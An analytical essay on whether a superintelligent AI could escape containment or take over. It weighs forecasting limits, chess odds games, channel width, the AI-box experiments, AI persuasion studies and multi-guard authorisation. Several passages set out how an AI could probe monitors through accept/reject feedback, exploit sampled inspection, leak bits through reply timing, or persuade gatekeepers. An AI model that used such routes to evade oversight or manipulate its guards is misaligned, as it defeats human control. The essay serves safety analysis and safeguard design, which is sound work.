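The classic test of predicting individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 teams thousands of facts about American children and their families, collected between birth and age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation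 in grades and in material hardship, and around a twentieth in the other four outcomes. These models did only slightly better than a simple model that used four pieces of information.

Nobody knows how much better a superintelligence would have done than the entrants in the Fragile Families Challenge, who used data from children's first nine years to predict outcomes at age fifteen. A great deal happens to a child between nine and fifteen, and most of it isn't in that data. The challenge is good evidence that long-range predictions about individuals are hard, but an AI trying to escape may only need to predict what someone will do that afternoon.

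AI systems have since become much better at forecasting public events. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the bots trailed by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 points in early 2026. On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point gap means that the bots typically gave the right answer about 82 per cent as much probability as the professionals did, and a 1.25-point gap means about 99 per cent as much. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, though nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

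In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The humans last made forecasts for this benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had raised this objection in April, when superforecasters still led clearly on questions taken from prediction markets. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair.) Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a more awkward problem. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price for each market question, and none of the 527 entrants, including the human superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price by August.

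These results leave open whether AI will forecast far better than the best humans. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that it won't, at least for geopolitical events, because trained humans are already close to the "irreducible error" that comes from randomness in the events. Scott Alexander, who quotes them in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), generally disagrees with them but considers this prediction an excellent test of their views. If AI forecasting levels off near the level of the best humans, they may be right about other skills too. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

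Even excellent forecasters are far from near-certainty. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench as of October 2025. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so zero is perfect. A forecaster who was always 91 per cent sure and was right 91 per cent of the time would score about 0.081. A plan with ten steps in a row, each 91 per cent reliable, would work about 39 per cent of the time. However, an AI might choose steps that are easier to predict than the ForecastBench questions, and it might not have to plan all ten in advance.

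### Steering without predicting

In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, several people objected that Heninger had proved the wrong thing. You can't predict a pinball for long, but one commenter quoted the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. Heninger had explained that they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that brings it back, and keep it away from the disks. This makes it hard to accept his statement that you can't plan a consistently good strategy if you can't predict what will happen.

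Feedback removes the 12-bounce limit, because you never have to predict more than one bounce ahead. Suppose a camera measures the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce, and a magnet nudges the ball back towards the path you want. The error grows about fivefold, to half a millimetre, before you correct it. Engineers use the same principle in experimental fusion reactors, where a fast but fairly simple control system holds highly chaotic hot gas in place. As one commenter put it, faster control, better prediction and more powerful intervention can substitute for one another, so an AI that reacts quickly can manage with poor predictions.

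An agent can also choose plans that work in most of the ways things might turn out. An AI that sends the same dishonest job offer to 10,000 strangers needn't know who will accept. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting, the chance that at least one does is above 99.99 per cent. Someone who only wanted a high score at pinball could get one without predicting the ball's path, by bribing an expert to play or opening the back of the machine. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if chaos made planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either, but they plan successfully all the time.

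I think this reply succeeds against the claim that chaos makes escape impossible, but according to AI Impacts, anyone steering a chaotic system has to make corrections faster than the errors grow. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay noted that once you lose contact with such a system, it stops doing what you wanted. Another pointed out that the people you are trying to steer can make their own corrections, even if they are less intelligent than you, as long as they react faster. The same commenter also said they can base some decisions on randomness that you can't influence.

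Suppose a guard inspects one output in ten, chosen by rolling a die. An AI that needs to get one harmful output past him succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If its plan needs 50 harmful outputs, the chance that he inspects none of them is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5 per cent. Greater intelligence does not improve those odds unless the AI can learn or influence the rolls, or make its harmful outputs look harmless.

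### What the AI still needs

The argument for escape therefore requires only a weaker premise than near-perfect prediction: *the AI can find a course of action that gets past the safeguards in most of the ways things might turn out, given what it can observe and correct along the way.* This premise is far more plausible, and chaos theory doesn't refute it, but the conclusion then depends on how much the AI can observe and how often it can try.

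To counter premise 3, a safeguard has to deny the AI feedback and repeated trials. For example, if an electronic lock with a six-digit code shows whether each wrong guess was too high or too low, anyone can open it within 20 guesses by halving the range each time. If it shows only that the guess was wrong, a thief needs about 500,000 guesses on average. If it also shuts down for good after three wrong guesses, the chance of opening it is three in a million, even for a superintelligent thief.

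It is much harder to treat a working AI this way. A programming assistant has to run its code and see the error messages to be of much use. Companies also run many copies of the same AI, which talk with millions of people. That amounts to a huge number of trials if the copies can share what they learn or the company trains the next version on the results. A company could let the AI see whether its code works while hiding whether a monitor flagged it, and could keep records of its safeguards out of the training data. Some information would still get through, because an AI that sees its work accepted or rejected can often guess why. Twenty such yes-or-no results could in principle distinguish between about a million possible safeguard setups, if the AI could choose its tests freely and nobody became suspicious of them.

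## The premise that intelligence makes up for time and resources

Testing a safeguard takes time, and using what you learn may take money, equipment or helpers. A confined AI starts with very little of these, while the people guarding it can draw on a whole economy. Arguments that the AI would defeat the safeguards anyway rely on the premise that *a large enough cognitive advantage outweighs any deficit in time, materials, money and position*. Position includes legal rights, official authority and control of the off switch.

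The premise is false if it means that intelligence can make up for any shortage of time or resources, since an AI whose computers have no electricity can't do anything. But the argument for escape requires only that the AI's advantage in ability over those guarding against it outweigh the shortages it will actually face. To judge whether it does, we need to know roughly how much intelligence it takes to make up for a given shortage.

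Popular comparisons do little to support this premise, because the side that represents the superintelligence usually has more resources too. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war against a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The modern army would win because of its weapons. Its soldiers are no cleverer than the cavalrymen and would probably lose without their equipment.

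The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a superintelligence could kill us all, and compares it to the parent of a five-year-old. Small children can't deceive their parents for long because they don't know what will give them away, such as superglue all over their hands. But the parent also has resources the child lacks, including the house and the car keys. A fairer comparison would be a parent locked in a cellar with the bolt on the outside. The parent could probably talk a five-year-old into opening it, which suggests that relying on a human gatekeeper is risky. If the child can't reach the bolt, the parent's intelligence is much less useful.

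### Escape and takeover

An AI would need far fewer resources to escape from a box than to take over the world. It might escape in seconds, using only a software flaw and the computer it is already running on. To take over the world, it would need electricity, chips and factories, plus people or machines to keep them running. The premise that intelligence makes up for a lack of resources is therefore much more plausible for an escape than for a takeover.

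Many arguments support either the claim that an AI could escape or the claim that it could then take over, and assume the other. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, for example, is about takeover and assumes the escape. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence about escape, but it is weak evidence about whether the agents involved could have gone on to take over a country.

Even an AI that gained a lot of power might not take all power away from people. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things AI systems might do: illegitimately control what people do, leave them unable to build decent lives, or end humanity's influence over how civilisation develops. He concludes that powerful AI could disempower people in various ways, but that the most radical ways require extremely strong AI power, and he considers the case for expecting that much power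 speculative. An escaped AI could grow rich and cause a great deal of trouble while people still ran most of the world. Containment would still have failed, though, and the AI's makers might never get it back.

### The nanotechnology argument

Written out as an argument, Yudkowsky's scenario goes roughly like this:

1. Physics permits microscopic machines that copy themselves using only sunlight and air.
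2. A superintelligence could design them, along with a cruder first stage that would build them.
3. It could get people to make the first stage without knowing what it was.
4. The machines would spread everywhere before anybody noticed.
5. So a superintelligence with internet access could kill everyone, even if it started with almost nothing.

The scenario leaves almost no room for trial and error. The AI has to work out the design from existing data and calculation. The first stage has to work when a stranger assembles it with ordinary equipment, and the later stages have to work even though nobody has built anything like them. The finished machines then have to survive outdoors, in conditions the AI could only simulate. If something fails, the AI has to find out why from a distance, and the failure must not expose the AI.

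In MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky acknowledges that training an AI on a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, so an AI that succeeded would have to carry over skills from cheaper tasks. His point is that good behaviour would have to carry over too, but this also shows how much his scenario requires of the AI.

According to Kraus, the 2025 book replies that a superintelligence would use advanced simulations and extract all the information it could from existing observations. It would also overengineer its technology to work despite any remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories and tools. Overengineering is probably the best of these ideas, but it depends on knowing what might go wrong and roughly how badly. An engineer who isn't sure how strong a batch of steel is can use twice as much because she has that knowledge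 from experience. Nobody has such experience with self-copying machines. Kraus grants that the techniques could produce very large speed-ups, but still thinks that inventing microscopic factories might be hard, especially for a moderately superhuman AI.

The book's own story relies less on getting a design right the first time. Its AI, Sable, steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic before it becomes a true superintelligence, and the tiny factories come later. This sequence is easier to believe as engineering, but it takes years, so Sable has to go undetected for much longer.

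In his 2022 essay "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that by the time an AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have transformed human research and development. If he is right, the nanotechnology scenario matches a future attacker against present-day defenders, but AI could still kill people in more ordinary ways before then.

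### How much time thinking can save

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, listed factors that limit the benefits of greater intelligence. They include the speed of the outside world (cells take time to grow), missing data, chaotic systems, laws and habits that people won't change quickly, and the laws of physics. He expected AI to overcome many of these limits over time, though not immediately. He estimated that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

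Amodei was writing about AI that helps people. A hostile AI wouldn't have to wait for regulators to approve its experiments, but it would have to work in secret, so it couldn't openly hire a thousand laboratories.

A simple formula shows why thinking faster isn't enough. Suppose a project needs *C* years of thinking at human speed and *n* rounds of experiments, each of which takes *d* years and depends on the one before. If the AI thinks *s* times faster than a human, the project takes

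*T* = *C*/*s* + *n* × *d*.

A ten-year project might consist of five years of thinking and 20 rounds of experiments that take three months each. Kraus mentions that machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, the thinking would take less than two days, but the experiments would still take five years. If better planning cuts the 20 rounds to four, the project takes one year. If the AI also uses the first round to build equipment that shortens the remaining three to a month each, it takes six months.

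The replies in the 2025 book address the right part of the formula. But nobody knows how far *n* and *d* can fall for a superintelligent AI, because none has ever existed. An AI that needs six months would also have to stay hidden or undefeated for that long.

Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She thinks people often credit individual intelligence with what whole societies have built up. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace accepts that an AI can get much of society's knowledge by reading, but reading doesn't give it physical resources such as factories.

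Grace thinks a lot depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total. In her view, a group of AIs that together slightly surpassed von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but one as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence as "smarter than humanity collectively", which is closer to the second case. Her point about the Manhattan Project is therefore weak against the AI they describe, though it is a good reason not to expect the same feats from the first AI that is somewhat cleverer than a person.

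### Chess with missing pieces

Chess is one of the few fields where people have measured how much skill makes up for a lack of resources. In an "odds" game, the stronger player starts with a piece missing. Chess players have ratings, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 per cent of the points in ordinary games. Grandmasters are usually rated 2500 or above.

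titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes playing Stockfish, a program with an estimated rating of 3549, as an amateur at about 1100. In an ordinary game the amateur's chance would be about one in a million, but when Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur lost only one game in ten. The method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. A missing rook was much less help, and the first win took about 50 games. titotal concluded that there will always be some imbalance of resources too large for any intelligence to overcome, and that an AI caught early might face one.

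The amateur won partly because Stockfish wasn't playing to exploit an amateur. Several people noted in the LessWrong discussion of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will find the best reply. A player who is a queen down loses to best replies whatever she does, so she can win only by setting problems that a human will get wrong.

Chess programmers have since built programs that do this. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed how Leela Chess Zero, another very strong program, thinks about its opponent. The program first considers the opponent's possible replies in the usual way, but only briefly, and then fixes the proportions. If it has spent 60 of its first 100 looks on the best reply and 40 on a blunder, it goes on assuming a 40 per cent chance of the blunder, however much longer it thinks. Joshi tested this in games at queen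 odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with the new search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, too much computation made the program play worse, because it kept finding the replies that would refute its tricks. The extra computation helped only when the program had a suitable model of an opponent who makes mistakes.

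The results against humans below come from Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman, a grandmaster, helps run these programs. Blitz games give each player a few minutes in total, and bullet games usually give about one.

| Leela starts without | Time limit | Human opponents | Leela's result |
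|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 9½–4½ |
| A rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Tournament players, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen (the human has one knight fewer) | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster above 2700 at blitz | Lost 14–20 |
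| A queen | Bullet | Nakamura | Drew the match |

The chess engine Leela can give a much smaller handicap when people have time to think. At rook odds, it performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz but 2321 in slow games, although it moved quickly in both. In the queen-for-knight games, giving the human one extra second per move lowered Leela's rating by more than 100 points. Humans needed over 70 moves on average to win, so the extra seconds added up, though practice in the faster games may also have helped them.

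The handicap needed for an even match also shrinks as the human's rating rises. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow chess, a player rated about 2400 would be an even match for Leela without a rook, and a player rated about 2600 for Leela without a knight. In January 2025, grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading a slow match at knight odds 4–3 with one game left, according to a message quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). In blitz, Kaufman estimates that a player rated between 2300 and 2400 would be an even match for Leela without a queen. So a player rated about 2400 is roughly even with Leela without a queen in blitz, or without a rook in slow chess.

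Online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players move to a smaller handicap once they start winning, and that they match Leela's speed when they shouldn't. Prize money in Jerusalem gave the players a reason to be careful, and nobody there won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 per cent. But even a beginner can win with a large enough handicap. One person who had played about 15 ordinary chess games beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights.

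### What chess leaves out

Leela can win after starting without a rook only because its opponents make mistakes. The organisers ban players from using a chess program, and an opponent with Stockfish on a phone would presumably win easily with an extra queen. The results therefore apply to unaided people, whereas people guarding an AI could use other AI systems, if they could trust them.

Chess has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology, betrayal and a far greater choice of strategies all favour the more intelligent side in the real world. Speed also matters more there. One commenter on titotal's experiment noted that a chess program has to wait for its opponent's move, but a fast AI could take a thousand actions while a person took one. Another observed that someone clever with few resources would first hide, make allies and build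 up strength rather than start a war, and chess doesn't allow that.

But people can also change the rules to help the defence, which a losing chess player can't do. One person in the same discussion feared that a clever enemy could destroy an economy by secretly flooding it with forged money, as Nazi Germany hoped to do to Britain. Another replied that the government could use tax and bank records to restore people's savings, then issue new notes. The imbalance of resources in a real conflict could also be much larger than a queen in chess. titotal imagines every army in the world fighting an AI that still depends on people for its electricity, and says that intelligence would not easily save it from a missile heading for its servers.

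Leela had also practised. By December 2025 its odds programs had played over a million games against people, always under the same rules. An AI taking over the world would have no comparable record of earlier takeovers to learn from.

Chess is good evidence that intelligence can make up for a large shortage of resources, but that it makes up for less when the opponent is skilled and has time. This evidence can't be used to estimate how large a shortage a superintelligence could overcome outside chess.

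### Limits that AI has already passed

People who announce what AI can't do have a poor record. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* used chess ratings to estimate that AlphaZero, rated about 3500, would play like a 1500 player without its queen, so a grandmaster should reliably crush it. Kaufman's figures for Leela, a later program, put its strength without a queen about 850 points above that estimate in blitz. A typical grandmaster would still be the favourite, so the paper's conclusion was roughly right, but its estimate was far too low.

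Yudkowsky's favourite example is protein folding, working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could do this without planet-sized computers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system far short of superintelligence, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. AI has made similar progress in mathematics. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of research-level questions. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set.

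AI's past successes are a good reason to distrust any claim that a purely intellectual task is beyond it. They are weaker evidence about physical tasks, because most of them depended on existing data or on practice that took little time and few resources. AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself. If each game had been a day-long laboratory experiment, a thousand laboratories working in parallel would have needed about 120 years.

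AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures from roughly 170,000 that scientists had worked out through laboratory experiments over about fifty years. Biologists can now often get in minutes a structure that used to take months of laboratory work. AI can therefore turn some physical tasks into intellectual ones, and a superintelligence would presumably do this far more often. This would be easiest where people have already done many similar experiments, but they have done almost none on the diamond-like self-copying machines in Yudkowsky's scenario.

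## The premise that any useful channel is enough

An AI without laboratories or factories can still use other people's if those people carry out its instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to pose a dilemma in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI is safe but useless if it can't affect the world, and no longer safe if it can, even through one person. In their example, only Alice is allowed to talk to the AI, and her employers hope to get miraculous new technology through her. To build it, she will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, and she will then be acting as the AI's arms and legs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a hostile AI would need people like her, at least until robots are as dexterous and common as humans.

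Yudkowsky and Soares keep this separate from the claim that a clever enough AI could talk any guard into releasing it. They think it probably could, but Alice doesn't have to betray anyone. She only has to do her job. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that can't affect the world is useless.
2. So a useful AI has some channel through which it affects the world.
3. The AI can use any such channel to do things that its makers don't want.
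4. So a useful AI isn't safe.

Step 3 is true, but it leaves open how bad those things are. A pocket calculator that gave one wrong answer a year would also do something its owner didn't want. To show that safeguards fail, the argument must establish that the AI would do something much worse through the channel, such as getting out or killing a great many people. The hidden premise is that *every channel wide enough for useful work is also wide enough for disaster*.

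How much harm an AI could do through a channel depends partly on how many bits get through and partly on what happens to them next. A single bit sent straight to a missile launcher is far more dangerous than a million bits that nobody can read.

### Four kinds of output

| Output | Bits that get through | Can a weaker checker verify it? | What remains dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or no answer | 1 per question | Sometimes, and often only afterwards | The worse of the two things people would do next |
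| A machine-checkable proof | 1, if only the checker reads it | Yes | A bug in the checker, or a theorem that doesn't mean what people think |
| The design of a small-molecule drug | About 200 | Partly, through trials | Rare or slow harm |
| Running code | Often millions | Partly | Anything the code has permission to do |

Suppose a hospital asks an AI which of two approved drugs to try first. A hostile AI can pick the worse drug, but it can't cause any outcome that a coin toss couldn't. Limiting the AI to a one-bit answer is a safeguard only if people have decided beforehand what they will do on either answer and find both actions acceptable. "Is it safe to connect you to the internet?" also has a one-bit answer, but a false "yes" could lead people to connect a hostile AI.

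A company that asks an AI enough narrow questions opens a wide channel, since about 200 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to specify a drug molecule. The timing of an answer can also carry information. If the AI chooses when to reply, and someone outside can distinguish 1,024 delays, each reply carries ten extra bits. The company can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

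A proof may be thousands of pages long and still be safer than a piece of advice, because a simple program can check it. Suppose people state a conjecture, the AI writes a proof, and the checker prints "valid" or "not valid" and then deletes the proof. With a sound checker, the most a hostile AI can do is pretend that it failed to find a proof. But people who want to know why the conjecture is true have to read the proof, which exposes them to everything the AI chose to put in it. Some proofs would also be dangerous if malicious people obtained them, such as one that contained a fast way to break the ciphers that banks use.

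Chemists often estimate that there are around 10<sup>60</sup> possible small drug-like molecules. Specifying one takes about 200 bits, or 28 characters of a text message. A coronavirus genome is about 30,000 letters long, or 60,000 bits. A channel just wide enough to specify the useful molecule is therefore much too narrow to spell out a new virus of that size, so the premise that any useful channel is also wide enough for a harmful output is false in this case.

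The molecule itself might be the weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to examining a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick you. The comparison is fair when the goal is to understand the invention, but doctors sometimes use drugs they don't understand. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, relying on its effects on patients.

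But trials have gaps, and a hostile designer would aim for them. If none of the 3,000 people in a trial suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, which would harm 100,000 people if 100 million took the drug. A three-year trial would miss an effect that takes ten years to appear. The result could be a catastrophe, but people could stop taking the drug once they found out, and the AI would still be in its box.

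The premise comes closest to being true for running code. A one-megabyte program is eight million bits, and it acts within milliseconds, without a person having to carry out its instructions. Reviewers can test it and prove limited things about it, but a deliberate weakness may take up a single line. How much harm the program can do depends on its permissions. A program that draws charts on an isolated computer can't do much, but one on the company's own servers may run alongside the AI's safeguards.

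The premise is therefore false as a general claim. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that nobody will build a superintelligence and then use it only to prove conjectures. They write that the builders want intellectual feats beyond any human, and that a company that restricted its AI would lose control of the future to a more reckless one. That may well be right, and companies already sell AI that writes and runs code. But this reply replaces the claim that nobody can contain a useful AI with the claim that people won't settle for the kinds of useful AI they can contain. The new claim is about money and competition, and governments could make it false by agreeing on what companies may build. How much people would lose by settling depends on how much valuable work is easy to check reliably, which nobody seems to have measured.

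### The AI-box experiments

A narrow channel stays narrow only if the people in charge keep it that way. An AI that wins over its gatekeeper, the person who must consent before it gets more access, can have a channel of any width.

In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought they could always refuse to let an AI out. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat, with the doubter as gatekeeper. They would talk for at least two hours, and he would pay if the gatekeeper hadn't let him out by the end. He played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out.

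Those two games had no agreed rules apart from secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, and says he had already followed the ones that apply to the AI. Some of these rules make the game harder for the AI than real life would be. The person playing the AI can't offer or threaten anything outside the game. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking him into typing the words doesn't count. Getting him to accept the blueprint for a nanofactory doesn't count either, though it would be a success for a real AI. The gatekeeper may also be illogical or drop out of character.

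Other rules favour the AI. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the full time, and he alone can release the AI. He can't consult friends or insist on a committee. The AI player decides how every test turns out, so if he announces a cure for cancer, the cure works. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think it over, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. The rules remove the delay, second opinions and independent tests that a real laboratory could insist on. Yudkowsky chose them because he was testing the narrower claim that a much smarter mind could take over a human one through a text terminal.

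Yudkowsky later played three more games, which he describes in Read the Sequences' *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, after people started offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. The gatekeeper who lost has since said that they played out of curiosity about the method, and expressed doubt that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. Yudkowsky's two later losses fit that explanation but are too few to establish it.

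Yudkowsky's record is therefore three wins in five. Even if the five gatekeepers had been chosen at random, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. They weren't, because for the early games he chose people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, and for the later ones he chose people who could afford to lose the money. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

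Others have since played the AI box game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reports beating a gatekeeper called SoundLogic under stricter rules, which ban gatekeepers from reading Facebook during the game or answering every message with "k". At the time, Tuxedage knew of a great many games but only one AI win by anyone else besides Yudkowsky, and advised gatekeepers that they should win by default. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* describes another game that the gatekeeper lost. People are more likely to hear about a surprising AI win than about a gatekeeper who refused for two hours, so nobody knows how often the AI wins overall.

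Yudkowsky hasn't published any transcripts because, he says, readers would find the winning argument, decide it wouldn't have worked on them, and conclude that they were safe. He is probably right about how readers would react. But the secrecy means outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeeper was persuaded or gave in because he thought a win for the AI would teach people a useful lesson. One person who read the log of the SoundLogic game confirmed that the players had followed the rules, which is some reassurance.

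If the reports are honest, one win for the AI refutes the claim that no words could ever persuade a determined gatekeeper. But every gatekeeper knew that giving in would do nothing to the world, which makes it much easier to give in. On the other hand, a human played the AI and had only a couple of hours.

Someone later asked whether SoundLogic still stood by the decision to release the AI, and after "a fair bit of thought" SoundLogic said no. Release had seemed right to SoundLogic for quite a while, but that state of mind passed. If opening a real box took a week, and any gatekeeper could cancel during that week, an AI would have to keep its gatekeeper persuaded the whole time.

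### How persuasive AI is now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for everyone except the random members of the public. Some were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. These debaters helped to choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

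| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points, compared with the control group | How much further the AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They then moved people by 9.7 points, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. No individual human did reliably better than the AI's average.

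The most useful result for anyone designing a safeguard is that the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when its messages were limited to about the length and speed of a debater's. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words. Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly 50 words every minute and a half, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner's claims were false.

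Today's AI is less persuasive through a narrower channel, so a laboratory could reduce its persuasive power to that of a skilled human by limiting how much it may write to its gatekeeper. But the box games suggest that a skilled human can still be too persuasive, and a superintelligence might use 50 words better than a current model does.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This is evidence about behaviour as well as opinions, but donating part of a £1 bonus is very different from letting an AI out of confinement.

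Nobody had told the donors not to give or warned them that their partner might lie to get the money. They risked at most a pound, for a cause most people approve of. A gatekeeper has a duty to refuse, knows the AI may be trying to get out, and could lose his job or worse by agreeing. He is also much less willing to agree at the start. If a guard's willingness to open the box is 3 out of 100, a 13-point increase raises it to 16, and he still refuses. But averages can hide large changes in some people. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

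The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading wouldn't protect against an AI that needs only one moment of agreement, which is another reason to make release slow.

Real guards would be exposed to persuasion for longer than the participants in the opinion studies, whose conversations were with strangers and lasted a median of 14 minutes. A guard might talk to the same AI every working day for a year, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that an AI could build a great deal of trust before it began to manipulate anyone. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations add to the effect.

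The same paper compares superhuman persuasion to an adult persuading a child, but adults don't always succeed. In the discussion of Tuxedage's game, one commenter proposed a variant in which you find a two-year-old who hates you and persuade them to eat their vegetables. A much weaker mind can sometimes hold out by refusing to engage. A guard whose only job is to refuse can do this, but Alice can't, because she has to listen to the AI to get any use out of it.

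### More than one gatekeeper

Vermeer and Heitzenrater doubt that an AI could count on persuading people, and add that it would risk detection whenever it tried. They propose multi-party authorisation, which requires several people to approve an action before it happens, as when two officers must both turn their keys to launch a missile. Splitting a secret key among several guards enforces the same rule mathematically.

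Suppose each gatekeeper would yield with probability 0.5. If three of them decide independently, all three yield with probability 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 0.125. With ten, the probability is about one in a thousand. Adding gatekeepers helps only if all of them must agree to open the box. If any one of three can open it alone, the probability that it opens is 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a single gatekeeper.

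If a single argument sways either all of the guards or none of them, the probability stays at 0.5, however many there are. Reality is probably somewhere in between. As a simple model, let *q* be the probability that the guards all stand or fall together, and suppose that otherwise they decide independently. If each of *n* guards yields with probability *p*, then

P(all yield) = *qp* + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

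With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2, all three guards yield with probability 0.2. With ten guards, the probability that all ten yield is 0.101, about a hundred times what it would be if they were independent, and adding more guards never brings it below 0.1. After the first few guards, a laboratory gains much more by lowering *q* than by adding guards.

The proposal therefore also assumes, without saying so, that the guards are close to independent. Guards at one company have the same training and the same boss, and may share a fear of being beaten by a rival. Choosing people who differ may not solve this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, split by such things as demographics, politics and psychology. These group averages don't show whether one argument would win over three particular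 people, but they give little reason to hope that a mixed panel would be immune.

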